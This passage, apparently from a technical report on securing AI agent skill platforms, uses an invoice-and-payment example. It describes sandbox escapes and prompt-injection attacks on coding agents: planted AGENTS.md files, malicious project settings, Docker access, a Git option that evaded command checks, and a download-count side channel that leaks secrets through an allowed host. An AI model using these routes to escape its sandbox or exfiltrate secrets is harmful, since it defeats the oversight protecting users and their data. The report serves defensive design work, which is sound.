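If the sandbox limits only file access, invoice-reader's script can't open last year's accounts, but it can send its author the invoice it is reading. If the sandbox limits only network access, the script can read the whole file store and print what it finds, and the agent may then copy that output into an email. The script could also change a start-up file so that a program outside the sandbox later runs the script's code with full network access.

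Some skills need the network, for instance to look up an exchange rate. The usual solution is an outbound proxy, a program outside the sandbox that makes connections on the script's behalf:

1. The platform removes the sandbox's direct route to the internet and leaves a single connection, to the proxy.
2. The script asks the proxy to connect it to a named host.
3. The proxy looks for that name on a list of allowed addresses and refuses the request if it isn't there.
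4. If the name is on the list, the proxy opens the connection and passes encrypted traffic in both directions without reading it.

The first step is easy to overlook because most well-behaved programs use a proxy when an environment variable specifies one. But a hostile script can ignore the variable and connect directly.

Apache Magpie (2026), a framework of agent skills for people who maintain open-source software, describes the limits of its network proxy in its threat model. The proxy filters by host, and only for programs that follow the proxy setting. It doesn't inspect what they send, so data can still leave through an allowed host such as GitHub. Domain fronting is also out of scope. In this technique, a request appears to go to an allowed host on a shared delivery network but ends up at another site.

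A proxy that decrypts traffic can check the full address and the content, but the sandbox then has to trust the proxy's certificate, and the proxy handles every password that passes through it. ceLLMate, a sandbox for agents that use a web browser, also works at the level of individual web requests. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* explains that it does so because an agent may click on anything, but a change to a website has to reach the site's server as a request.

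Invoice-reader needs none of this, because its script can work offline. If a later version needs exchange rates, the platform can download them and put them in the sandbox as a file.

### Why enforcement code sits outside the sandbox

If the proxy ran inside the sandbox, the script might be able to stop it or edit its list. The same is true of any other code that enforces a rule. Apache Magpie includes a "steered agent" among its adversaries, a model that has read something hostile and may now produce any command and write any file the sandbox permits. The components that check those commands therefore run outside the sandbox. One hook inspects shell commands before they start, a tool performs only a fixed set of operations, and two gateways control network access and containers.

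The project also promises that code running outside the sandbox loads only from places that neither the agent nor a newly opened repository can write to. Otherwise, an agent could rewrite the guard's files from inside its sandbox. The project fixed bugs of this kind in its own tools. In one, a test runner followed links in its test files out of the sandbox. In another, Git hooks ran outside the sandbox.

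The same reasoning applies to settings. Magpie's tool for approved operations reads a policy file that names the repository it may change. Blocking the agent's editing tool from changing this file isn't enough, because a shell command can also write to it. So the approved-operations tool changes nothing unless the file matches, byte for byte, a copy the user placed outside every folder the agent can write to.

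The threat model lists gaps that remain in the outside layer. The command hook covers mainly Git and GitHub commands and wouldn't stop a command that reads the user's private keys. If the hook fails, the command still runs. The container gateway's default network mode also fails open, with a warning. These choices make some sense for a maintainer at her own keyboard, who may notice the warning. A hosted platform usually has nobody watching, so a failed check there should stop the action.

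One of the project's promises is that a project's own settings may add to the safety rules but not weaken them. The language model applies this restriction, not code, so a platform that copies the design should move the check into the outside layer.

### Isolation between extensions

A sandbox around the whole agent doesn't separate invoice-reader from pay-run. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) compares agents with operating systems, which give each running program its own memory. The tools in the agents it studied instead shared one context and left their intermediate results there. Separation happened only by accident, when the runtime summarised a long conversation and dropped some of it.

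Wu, Roesner and colleagues (2024), in *IsolateGPT*, had already built a system with the missing separation, at a time when extensions were mostly apps for chatbots. It has a central hub and a separate "spoke" for each app:

1. The hub receives the user's request. A language model in the hub chooses an app and predicts which others it may need.
2. The hub starts a spoke, a separate process with its own model instance and memory. With the user's permission, it passes on the data the app needs.
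3. If the app needs help, its spoke asks the hub for a function, such as finding a file, without learning which other apps the user has installed. The hub replies with the format for the request and the answer.
4. The hub passes the request to the second spoke and the answer back, asking the user's permission each time. The receiving side drops any message in the wrong format.

Ordinary code, not a language model, passes the messages, so hostile text in a message can't redirect it. Free text can still carry an instruction to the model in the other spoke, so the design involves the user.

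Wu and colleagues compared IsolateGPT with an otherwise similar system in which all apps shared one context. They ran 1,598 attacks on both, using GPT-4. In IsolateGPT an attack could succeed only if the user approved a prompt, so they counted how often a prompt appeared. Grouping their categories gives these averages:

| Aim of the attack | Attacks | Succeeded with a shared context | Reached a permission prompt in IsolateGPT |
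|---|---|---|---|
| Take control of another app | 510 | 23.2% | 5.6% |
| Steal another app's data | 544 | 34.4% | 15.2% |
| Steal data from the system's memory | 544 | 3.2% | 2.0% |
| All | 1,598 | 20.2% | 7.6% |

Each of those prompts carried a warning that the request looked unexpected. No attack succeeds if the user heeds the warnings, but the success rate could reach 7.6% if the user approves everything. Isolation alone therefore stopped somewhat more than half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and whether the rest succeeded depended on the user. Most attacks also failed on the shared system, because GPT-4 recognised many of them.

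Separating the apps did little to limit what they could do. Both systems got 95% of the final answers right on tasks where apps had to work together, and IsolateGPT took less than 30% longer than the other system on about three-quarters of the queries. Wu and colleagues left attacks within a single app out of scope, so a hostile email could still take over the email app, but it couldn't reach the file store without another prompt.

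Few later papers build directly on the idea of separating third-party extensions from each other. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* lists five papers on isolation, and judging by its descriptions, only IsolateGPT focuses mainly on this. The others deal with browsing, handing control to a human, and the overhead of saving and restoring an agent's state.

Separate contexts also fail if the extensions share a folder. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Elad Meged of the security company Novee explained how the attack on Codex through AGENTS.md worked. OpenAI's affected workflow ran Codex twice to sort bug reports. According to *Elad Meged (Novee Security)*, an attendee's notes on the talk, the first run read the untrusted report and had no access token. The second had a token and started only after a program had checked the first run's answer.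 But both runs used the same folder, which the program didn't check, so the first could leave an AGENTS.md file there that the second loaded as instructions. OpenAI split the workflow into two jobs with separate copies of the files and made the sandbox read-only.

Invoice-reader and pay-run therefore need separate folders as well as separate contexts. If the runtime passes each bill from invoice-reader to pay-run as a record in a fixed format, pay-run never reads any other file that invoice-reader's script has written.

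### How sandboxes have failed

*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) describes seven ways out of the restrictions on four coding agents. All three researchers work for Pillar, a security company that sells software to monitor this kind of problem, but the agents' vendors confirmed the flaws. In most cases, the agent wrote a file it was allowed to write, and a program outside the sandbox later ran the file or loaded it as settings, so the agent never broke the sandbox itself.

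| What went wrong | Example | Missing check | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sandbox allowed anything it didn't list as forbidden | Google's Antigravity left parts of macOS reachable that could start programs outside | A block on everything not explicitly allowed | Google accepted the report but downgraded it as hard to exploit |
| Project settings ran as code | An extension in the code editor Cursor ran a copy of Python that the agent had altered | Approval before an outside program runs something the agent wrote | Fixed |
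| The runtime approved "safe" commands by name | Codex allowed a Git command that only looked read-only | A check of the whole command, including its options and settings | Fixed in version 0.95.0 |
| A powerful background service was within reach | Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI could contact Docker, a program that runs containers | A block or filter between the agent and the service | Fixed |

An agent that can send commands to Docker can reach the host's files without direct access to them, because Docker can start a container that has access. One remedy is Magpie's container gateway, which sits between the agent and the container service and refuses containers with special privileges or access to folders outside the project. Magpie doesn't claim that the gateway stops a container that exploits a kernel flaw.

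The bookkeeper's platform has a version of the second problem. Bills.csv is plain data to pay-run, but a spreadsheet program may treat a cell's contents as a formula. If she downloads and opens the file, text from a supplier's invoice could run as a formula on her own computer, outside the sandbox. The runtime should write supplier names in a form that spreadsheets treat as text.

In Google's Gemini CLI, hostile code could run before any sandbox existed. The Hacker News (2026) quotes Novee's April report, which found that an outsider could run commands on the host by getting malicious content loaded as the agent's configuration. OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), a copy of the advisory of 24 April, explains that Gemini CLI automatically trusted the project folder and loaded settings from it when running in an automated job with no user present. A job that reviewed a stranger's code could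 therefore load settings the stranger had written.

The advisory rates the flaw 10 out of 10. Since version 0.39.1, Gemini CLI loads such settings only if someone has explicitly marked the folder as trusted. The same version fixed a second flaw, in which the agent ignored its list of permitted commands whenever automatic approval was on. Google warned that both changes could break existing jobs.

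*My Agentic Trust Issues* (Lisichkin, 2026) shows that anyone who could open a public issue on GitHub could have gained control of Gemini CLI's repository, and with it the code that other people install.

Google had therefore fixed the start-up flaw more than three months before Meged's talk. The attendee's notes don't mention it, but they describe how a Google workflow exposed its secrets. The workflow removed passwords from the agent's environment variables, but the agent could still read them from the process that had started it. To protect the passwords, the workflow had to keep them where the agent's process couldn't read them. Underhill (2026), in *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents*, adds that Novee found its flaws in the vendors' own repositories, which used default settings.

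Anthropic needed three rounds of fixes for the version of Claude Code that runs in GitHub's automated jobs. *Elad Meged (Novee Security)* gives the sequence:

- Claude Code put shell commands through 23 checks, but none of them covered an ordinary Git option that names a program to run. Anthropic removed most shell commands.
- More than 40 "read-only" commands still ran without approval. A second list was supposed to keep such commands inside the project folder, but some were missing from it, so the agent could read files elsewhere. Anthropic at first replied that the list wasn't a security barrier, and later closed the channel through which Meged had got the secrets out.
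- The agent could still fetch pages from about 98 pre-approved hosts without asking. One of them was Hugging Face, a site where anyone can publish AI models.

The third flaw could leak a secret even if the agent contacted only allowed addresses. Hugging Face counts a request for certain files as a download and displays the total. An attacker could publish several models, get the agent to choose which one to request based on the next character of a secret, and work out that character from the download counts. The agent never uploaded anything, so a filter that checked outgoing data for secrets would have found none.

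INCIBE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), an entry in a database kept by Spain's cybersecurity institute, explains that Claude Code had approved the site by its host name alone. Claude Code therefore allowed every page on it, including pages that strangers controlled, even when the user had restricted the agent's tools. OSV's *CVE-2026-54316* lists version 2.1.163 as the fix.

INCIBE's entry lists the severity as medium, which seems low for an agent that holds payment keys. For each host on its own list, a team should ask whether outsiders can publish there and whether they can detect a visit. If they can do both, attackers can use the host to extract secrets, so the platform should allow only specific pages or fetch the pages itself.

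### What current products isolate by default

Li and colleagues and *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) described these defaults in April 2026:

| Product | Default | What that leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Skills on the Claude API | A container that Anthropic manages | What the agent does with the script's output |
| Claude Code on the user's computer | The user's own account, with file and network isolation as options | Everything the user can reach, until she turns both on |
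| Codex-style agents in the cloud | A separate sandbox for each task, with its own copy of the files, network restrictions and resource limits | Anything the task puts in the sandbox or the network rules allow |
| Remote MCP servers | The server owner's machine | Data the agent sends there |
| Local MCP servers | No isolation unless the client adds it | Everything the user can reach |

*Externalization in LLM Agents* treats Claude Code's permission modes as another form of sandboxing, alongside the separate cloud machines. But a permission mode determines whether a command starts, while a sandbox limits what the command can reach once it is running.

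A setting may also have no effect, as with the pins in Plugin4Shell. The platform's team can check for this by running a harmless script that tries to read a marker file outside its folder, find a fake key in the process that started it, and contact a server the team controls. All three attempts should fail. The team should repeat the test after every update and also run it with a project settings file present, because Gemini CLI's sandbox would have passed a test that began only after the sandbox had started.

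### Misuse of access the task requires

A sandbox can only remove access that a task doesn't need. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* reports an attack on Claude Code and Codex that used instructions hidden in a codebase. The victim only had to ask the agent, in its automated review mode, to check that code for vulnerabilities, and the attack needed no plugin, hook or unusual setting. The agent had to read the hidden instructions to review the code.

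Invoice-reader's script can still print the wrong account number even when it runs in a Firecracker virtual machine with one PDF, no keys and no network. Pay-run has to reach the payments API, so isolation can't separate a correct payment from a fraudulent one. The platform has to narrow the access itself, for instance by giving pay-run a credential that can pay only approved suppliers.

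## How should a platform hand out permissions, credentials and data?

A platform has three ways to narrow the access that a task requires. It can grant each skill a short list of actions, keep keys where no skill can read them, and control which data may influence which action.

### Permissions that bind

A permission list binds if the runtime blocks everything that isn't on it. The extension's author declares what the extension needs in a form that a program can read, and the runtime grants only

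*G* = *D* ∩ *U* ∩ *P*,

where *D* is the declared scope, *U* is what the user lets the agent do, and *P* is what her organisation's policy allows. Suppose a new version of invoice-reader also wants exchange rates and the whole mailbox:

| Action | Declared (*D*) | User allows (*U*) | Policy allows (*P*) | Granted (*G*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read PDF attachments | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Run the bundled script | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
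| Write to bills.csv | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Download exchange rates | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Read all other mail | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Make a payment | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The last row closes the consent gap. The bookkeeper lets her agent make payments, but invoice-reader can't make them because its author didn't request that permission. Binding also gives authors a reason to declare everything. If invoice-reader's author forgets to list the script, the skill fails the first time anyone tests it. An author could respond by requesting too much, which is why the user and the policy also limit the skill's permissions.

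Many runtimes decide whether to allow a command by comparing its text with a list of patterns. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) explains why this is brittle. In March 2026, a bug in Claude Code made it check only the first of several joined commands against its list of forbidden ones. Even without such a bug, blocking a command that reads a file doesn't stop a short Python program from opening the same file.

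Their own system, ELBA, attaches permission to the file. The model writes small programs in Haskell, and before each one runs, a type checker rejects it if it would exceed its permissions. To open a file, the program needs a token for the folder, which is a capability in Hardy's sense. The program can narrow the token to a subfolder but can't forge one. An agent can also start a second agent with tighter limits than its own, but never looser ones. A platform needs the same rule for skills that call other skills.

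### The allowed-tools field

According to Anthropic, the skill format's allowed-tools field lists the tools that an agent in Claude Code may use without asking, and every other tool stays available under the session's usual rules. If invoice-reader listed only a PDF tool, the agent could still send mail whenever the user's settings allowed it, and adding the mail tool to the list would let it do so without a prompt. Red Hat's advice to use the field as a limit therefore doesn't work in Claude Code.

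The grant ends when the user sends her next message, which is a sensible limit. However, when Claude Code runs non-interactively, it applies the grant even to a skill in a project folder that the user has never trusted.

The field's effect has also changed over time. In May 2026 Anthropic's *Agent Skills in the SDK* still confirmed that the Agent SDK, the company's toolkit for building agents, ignored the field, as Li and colleagues had found. By November Anthropic had revised the page, and the SDK now accepts the field as pre-approval. An unedited skill that could not approve its own tools in May might therefore do so in November.

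Claude Code has another field, disallowed-tools, that does remove tools until the user's next message. But the field isn't part of the standard, and claude.ai returns an error if someone uploads a skill with a non-standard field. An author therefore can't restrict a skill in a way that works everywhere. The Agent Skills specification lets an author mention network access in a free-text note of up to 500 characters, but a runtime can't enforce that note.

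An organisation's administrator can override skill authors by making Claude Code ignore allowed-tools in project and personal skills. The organisation's own rules then apply to the listed tools.

### How fine should permissions be?

How finely to divide permissions is an open problem, according to Li and colleagues. Very fine permissions lead users to approve requests carelessly, just as too many prompts do, as early versions of Android showed. Coarse permissions hardly restrict anything.

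The runtime needs more detail than the user, though. The runtime can enforce "PDF attachments in messages received since 1 March" while the screen shows "Read PDF attachments". The screen should show a distinction only if it might change the bookkeeper's answer. She might well allow payments to approved suppliers and refuse payments to anyone else, but she has no opinion about which of two mail operations fetches an attachment. Her firm can settle other questions once for everybody, such as whether third-party skills may use the network.

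Updates raise the same problem. Li and colleagues suggest asking for new approval only when a change passes some threshold, but the threshold is hard to set for prose, because a single new sentence can redirect every payment. Binding declarations allow a simpler test, in which the runtime asks the bookkeeper to approve again only if *D* has grown. The platform's reviewers check changes that stay within *D*.

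### Credential brokers

Pay-run needs a key to the payments API to use its permission to make payments, and a key is easy to copy. Red Hat warns against storing credentials in plain text or inside a skill, and notes that the skill specification prescribes no method for handling them.

A credential broker is a program outside the sandbox that holds the keys and uses them on a skill's behalf. For one of the bookkeeper's payments, it could work like this:

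1. When she connects her account, the platform puts the key in a store that only the broker can read.
2. The runtime starts pay-run and records which skill, customer and task the sandbox belongs to.
3. Pay-run sends the broker a request to pay a supplier $4,120 for invoice 0417. The request contains no key.
4. The broker looks up the sandbox in the runtime's record and checks the operation, payee and amount against pay-run's permissions.
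5. If the request passes, the broker adds the key and forwards it to the payments API.
6. The broker removes any secret from the reply before passing it back.

Step 4 must not rely on anything pay-run says about itself, or another skill could claim to be pay-run.

Some skills need a direct connection to a service, for instance to upload large files. For these, the broker can issue a short-lived token limited to one task. A payment token might last ten minutes and cover one supplier and one amount. This is less secure than having the broker make the request, because a hostile script in the sandbox can copy the token, though the copy soon expires. If the payments company issues only tokens with full access, the broker should keep the token and make the request itself.

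At PocketOS, a broker would have kept the hosting account's token out of the agent's reach. But a broker only prevents credentials from being stolen. A hostile version of pay-run can still request a payment to the wrong person while the task is running, and the request comes from a skill that is allowed to make payments. Unless the broker checks the payee and amount, it is a confused deputy that uses its own authority to make the attacker's payment.

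The broker also concentrates risk, since a flaw in it could expose every customer's key. A platform should keep the broker small and give each customer a separate key.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Brokers protect keys, but the agent still has to read the bookkeeper's invoices and correspondence. An outsider can steal this data if the agent has access to private data, is exposed to untrusted content, and can send data out, a combination Simon Willison called the "lethal trifecta" in 2025. The attacker puts an instruction in the untrusted content, and an agent that follows it fetches the private data and sends it to the attacker.

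Meta's Rule of Two, from later that year, extends the idea to actions. Unless a person supervises it, an agent should have at most two of these in any one session:

- untrusted input
- access to private data or sensitive systems
- the ability to change something or communicate with the outside

An email account can supply all three by itself, because anyone can write to it, it holds private messages, and it can send mail. The bookkeeper's agent therefore broke the rule before she installed any skills.

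Splitting the work between invoice-reader and pay-run doesn't fix this, because suppliers' text still reaches pay-run through bills.csv. That means pay-run combines untrusted input with access to a bank account and the power to spend. Starting a new session clears the agent's context window but doesn't change the file.

An agent with only two of the three isn't always safe either. One that reads strangers' documents and can delete files may do a lot of harm without access to any private data. The rule works best as a quick test at installation, when the runtime can check from the permissions whether a customer's skills together have all three. It is too strict for everyday work, because an agent that pays bills will always fail it.

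### Labels on data

Information-flow control is more precise. It labels each piece of data, works out the label of anything derived from it, and checks the labels before each tool call. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of label.

An integrity label is either trusted or untrusted, and anything derived from both kinds is untrusted. A confidentiality label lists who may read the data, and anything derived from two sources is open only to people on both lists. Suppose the bookkeeper, her manager and Hart Supplies may read Hart's invoice, while the bookkeeper, her manager and a competitor of Hart's may read the competitor's price list. If the agent summarises both, the label on the summary is

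{bookkeeper, manager, Hart} ∩ {bookkeeper, manager, competitor} = {bookkeeper, manager}.

The runtime then refuses to email the summary to Hart. An ordinary permission to email suppliers would have let it through.

Two rules cover most tool calls. The "trusted action" rule requires the decision to make the call, and every argument that needs to be trusted, to come from a trusted context. The "permitted flow" rule requires everyone who receives the data to be on the data's list of readers.

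Somebody still has to decide which arguments must be trusted. *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that keep data between requests, rejects a call if any argument is below the required trust level. If the bookkeeper's platform required both a trusted payee and a trusted amount, pay-run could never pay a bill, because the amount always comes from the supplier. The platform should require only a trusted payee and let the daily cap limit the amount.

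The bigger difficulty is that after the model reads one untrusted invoice, anything it writes might derive from that invoice. A cautious runtime therefore has to label all of the model's later output untrusted, and the agent soon can't do anything that requires trusted input. *Sightline* (2026) uses the term "label creep" for labels that spread to a result from inputs that didn't affect it.

### CaMeL

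CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere published in 2025, avoids this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans. It builds on Willison's earlier idea of using two models, only one of which has tools. If the bookkeeper asks the agent to pay this week's bills, CaMeL works as follows:

1. A planning model reads her request, but none of the invoices, and writes a short Python program. The program fetches the PDFs, extracts the details and makes the payments.
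2. An interpreter runs the program. Wherever the program has to make sense of an invoice, it calls a second, quarantined model that has no tools.
3. The quarantined model's answer goes into a variable, which the program can pass on but the planning model never reads.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) writes this label as a pair, a set of sources and a set of readers.
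5. Before each tool call, a policy inspects the tool and its arguments. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes these policies as Python functions that allow or deny the call and give a reason.

A sentence hidden in an invoice can't add a step to the program, because the planning model never receives it. It can still change a value, for example by getting the quarantined model to return a fraudster's account number. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives an altered recipient as an example of what the policies catch. In the invoice case, the interpreter's record shows that the account number came from a PDF, so the policy can block the payment.

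CaMeL's policies each check one tool call at a time, so it has no natural way to express a rule about a whole run, such as requiring every payment to eventually appear in the ledger. *CaMeLoT* proposes a language for such rules. CaMeL also needs its program written in advance, which gets harder as tasks become less predictable. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted the method to agents that operate a computer, and its plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches. CaMeL's plans averaged about five calls and four branches on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office tasks with planted attacks.

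For an extension platform, the most serious limit is the threat model. Kolluri and colleagues assume, as CaMeL does, that the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy and only the data may be hostile. This fits the dishonest supplier well, but not the author of invoice-reader. A skill's instructions are meant to shape the plan, so if the planning model reads a hostile SKILL.md, the attacker helps to write the program. The platform could prevent this by hiding SKILL.md from the planning model, but then the skill would have no effect.

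A workable compromise is for the platform to show the planning model only reviewed and pinned instructions, label all script output as untrusted, and check every step of the program against the skill's permissions.

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes the harsher assumption that the agent's model may be working for the attacker. In its system, TACIT, the agent writes Scala code, and the compiler rejects any code that uses a capability the agent lacks. Private documents arrive in a sealed wrapper, and the agent's code can apply functions to the contents only if those functions can't write files or use the network. The agent could add up the invoices, for example, but it could not send them anywhere or read the total.

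Odersky and colleagues report no significant loss in task performance, but the guarantee depends on an experimental feature of the Scala compiler and on a correctly written library for each kind of access.

### What data-flow control costs

CaMeL's own paper reported that the system completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with its guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, calls this drop comparatively modest. When *SecureClaw* (2026) reran CaMeL through an adapter, none of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The adapter and the choice of model may account for part of the difference from CaMeL's original result, so a team should measure the drop on its own tasks.

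| Test | System | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SecureClaw*'s rerun of AgentDojo | CaMeL | 29.9% | 0% |
| | SecureClaw | 60.8% | Low, but above CaMeL's |
| *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, on AgentDojo | Policy based on labels | 33.2% | 0.6% |
| | Policy based on provenance | 62.5% | 0.9% |
| Zhou and colleagues, AgentDojo's Slack tasks with forced attacks, Claude Opus 4.7 | ELBA without policies | 71.2% | 42.2% |
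| | ELBA with policies | 47.8% | 0% |

Figures are comparable only within a test, and the ELBA rows count tasks completed while under attack.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compares two policies in the same system. The stricter one comes from FIDES, a label-based system built in 2025, and the other is based on where data came from. Switching from the first to the second nearly doubled the number of completed tasks, while the share of attacks that succeeded rose only from 0.6% to 0.9%. AgentDojo's built-in defence, which repeats the user's request after each batch of results, let 14.1% of attacks through.

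In the invoice example, suppose pay-run takes a supplier's name from the PDF and looks up the account number in the firm's approved list. Under strict labels, the account number is untrusted because pay-run used an untrusted name to find it, so the runtime blocks the payment. A provenance rule could instead accept any account number copied exactly from the approved list. That would let the payment through, but a hostile PDF could still influence which approved supplier receives the money.

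Zhou and colleagues found that AgentDojo's standard attacks no longer distinguish between defences on recent models. All four models they tested resisted all 105 attacks on the Slack tasks, even with the policies switched off. They therefore forced any agent that read a planted instruction to obey it. Up to 42% of these attacks succeeded without policies, depending on the model. Policies blocked all of them, but the models completed 33% to 44% fewer tasks. When both systems enforced their policies, ELBA still completed about twice as many attack-free tasks as CaMeL.

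*Sightline* tries to recover some of the lost work by estimating which inputs affected a tool call and dropping the labels from the others. In its test, none of 34 attack calls got past a policy like FIDES's, but with so few calls, the true failure rate could still be 8%.

Kolluri and colleagues object to the way researchers usually measure how much a defence hinders an agent. Researchers require the defended agent to finish each task without help, then compare its score with that of an undefended agent that would, in practice, stop for human approval before every consequential action. Kolluri and colleagues also count approvals. On AgentDojo, simple labelling reduced the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of completed tasks. Their own agent, Prudentia, also shows the model which labels and policies apply, so that it can plan around them. Prudentia needed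 up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than FIDES and completed up to 9% more tasks without any approvals. The approval counts assume that a person would have approved every request on a task that succeeded.

Prudentia also lets the user vouch for a document once instead of approving each action based on it, so an email with ten tasks takes one click instead of ten. The bookkeeper's platform should not offer this for whole invoices, because one click would also mark the account number as trusted. It could let her vouch for a single field instead.

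### The invoice example with all three controls

The authority graph had four routes from invoice-reader to the payments API. Permissions, a broker and data labels deal with them as follows:

| Route | What closes it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Through the agent | Invoice-reader has no permission to make payments | Nothing, if the runtime keeps the two skills' contexts apart |
| Through the payments key | The broker holds the key | Misuse by pay-run, which may ask the broker for payments |
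| Through the memory file | Invoice-reader has no permission to write to it | Other skills that may write there, whose entries need an untrusted label |
| Through bills.csv and pay-run | The payee must come from the approved list | A false amount, up to the daily cap, or the wrong approved supplier |

Only the labels block the last route, so the runtime has to store each field's label where neither skill can edit it and keep it there until pay-run reads the file.

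If the agent shows the bookkeeper an invoice's text, a sentence in it may also mislead her directly, persuading her to add a fraudster to the approved list. *SPA* treats the screen as one more destination and checks each item before displaying it. If an item fails, the rest of the plan can still continue. The bookkeeper's platform has to show her text from suppliers, so it should at least mark which words came from them.

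She gives up some convenience for this. If she tells the agent to do whatever Hart's email asks, she has to approve each consequential step. She has to enter new suppliers herself, and she can't install a skill until somebody has written a declaration for it. Her regular payments to known suppliers need no extra clicks.

### Should the skill standard change?

Li and colleagues want the standard to require declarations and oblige every runtime to enforce them. Without a declaration, a network filter has no list of addresses to allow, and a monitoring tool can't distinguish theft from normal work. They also argue that a declaration that only some runtimes enforce is worse than none, because it gives users false confidence. They propose tests to check whether a runtime enforces the security fields.

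They acknowledge that skill authors would have more to write and that rigid requirements could rule out useful skills. A foundation now governs the standard, but its members build their own runtimes, so new requirements would bind only those who adopt them.

Platforms tend to control permissions in the runtime. Anthropic's documentation directs people who want to block a tool everywhere to the permission settings, and Anthropic lets an organisation's rules override a skill's own tool list. Red Hat similarly recommends giving the agent only the user permissions that fit the task. This makes sense because the platform trusts the skill's author least, different runtimes offer different tools, and thousands of existing skills declare nothing but still need limits.

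The runtime has to enforce permissions under either approach, so the disagreement is over who supplies the list of permissions. A platform that works it out alone has to guess what a stranger's script needs, and will sometimes block something essential or allow too much. The script's author knows what it needs, and could write that down once in a common format. The history of allowed-tools supports Li and colleagues here, since even one company's products handled the field differently for a time. But a required field would achieve little without the tests to go with it.

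The bookkeeper's platform can require skill authors to include a declaration before it lists their skills, without waiting for the standard. The declaration can go in the format's existing metadata field for extra properties. Other runtimes can ignore the entry, so the skill still works elsewhere, but without the protection.

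## How can a team tell whether its threat model is good enough?

The bookkeeper's platform now has a boundary diagram, an authority graph, an action inventory and a set of controls. These could all look finished and still miss an important attack. Nobody has a complete list of threats to compare them with, but a team can check its threat model against past incidents, its own assumptions and trials on the running platform.

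### Past incidents

Li and colleagues divide the threats to skills into 19 scenarios, such as lookalike names and unpinned packages, and map seven documented incidents to them. Two of the seven were criminal campaigns, and researchers demonstrated or reported the other five. For each incident, a team can ask whether it would have predicted the attack from its own threat model. The answer should be "yes" only if the model specifies the route, the missing check and the loss. "Somebody may publish a malicious skill" is too vague to count, because it fits almost all seven incidents.

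| Incident | What the attack relied on | Is it in the bookkeeper's model? |
|---|---|---|
| Ransomware in a GIF converter | A script with all of the user's access | Yes, at the boundary between script and host |
| ClawHavoc | Lookalike names, inflated rankings, theft of stored passwords | Yes, among the routes through the registry |
| Claude Code's settings flaws | Project settings that started programs and redirected the agent's requests | Partly: the runtime's own key to the language model is missing |
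| SafeDep's demonstration | A package that changed after review | Yes, as the arrow from the package index |
| Mitiga's demonstration | Ordinary file reads that left the audit log empty | Partly: the theft is there, but not the gap in the log |
| The Paperclip copies | Lookalike names, inflated rankings, copies that outlived the takedown | Yes, under revocation |
| AIR's test skill | Instructions on a web page that changed after review | Yes, because a pin doesn't cover web content |

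The two partial answers are the useful ones because they show what is missing. In the first case, the authority graph has a node for the payments key but none for the key that the runtime uses to send requests to the language model. The team should add that node and trace who can change the address the requests go to. The second case is a skill that the security company Mitiga published in February 2026. It was disguised as a testing tool and copied a developer's whole codebase in four user interactions. The bookkeeper's platform records which skills it loads, but to detect a skill like this it would also need to record which files each skill reads and where data goes, and compare that with the skill's declaration.

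Five full matches out of seven are weaker evidence than they seem, because the people who built the model already knew about these incidents. Li and colleagues' taxonomy has the same weakness, since they drew part of it from public reports of attacks. Their mapping allows a harder test, which is to remove one incident, list the scenarios in the other six, and check whether that list covers the one removed. It does so only for ClawHavoc, because each of the other six incidents involves at least one scenario that appears in no other incident. The test is somewhat unfair, because Li and colleagues chose incidents with different root causes, but it suggests that a list of past attacks is a poor guide to the next one. They partly avoid this problem by also deriving threats from the design of the skill format, and eight of their 19 scenarios appear in none of the seven incidents.

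A fairer test uses incidents that become public after the team has saved a dated copy of its model. Apache Magpie's maintainers instead tested a draft of their threat model on about 40 past issues and alerts, without revealing the known outcomes, because they use the model to decide which security reports to accept. Three claims in the draft would have led them to dismiss problems the project had already fixed. One of these claims excluded development tools as unsupported, although the project had fixed a sandbox escape in one of them. The maintainers narrowed all three, and a later review found two more that were too broad. Overly broad exclusions are easy to miss because teams stop looking for threats they have ruled out of scope.

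### An assumption register

Every control in the model rests on assumptions. A register lists each assumption with the check that enforces it and an event that would prove it false. For the bookkeeper's platform, part of it might look like this:

| Assumption | Check that enforces it | Event that would prove it false |
|---|---|---|
| The runtime loads only reviewed versions | A hash of every file, computed at loading | An altered test package loads |
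| Invoice-reader's script has no network access | A sandbox with no route out | A server the team controls receives a request from it |
| Pay-run can pay only approved accounts | The broker compares each account number with the list | A test payment to an unlisted account goes through |
| Withdrawn permissions stop working at once | The runtime checks permissions at every call | A session that is already open still uses one |
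| The platform can restore deleted files | Backups under separate credentials | A practice restoration fails |
| The bookkeeper rings new suppliers before approving them | None | She approves a test supplier without ringing |

The last row has no check, so the platform is relying on a habit. For that reason, it keeps the first payment small. The third column matters because a plausible assumption can go untested for a long time, as the assumption about pinned plugins did before Plugin4Shell.

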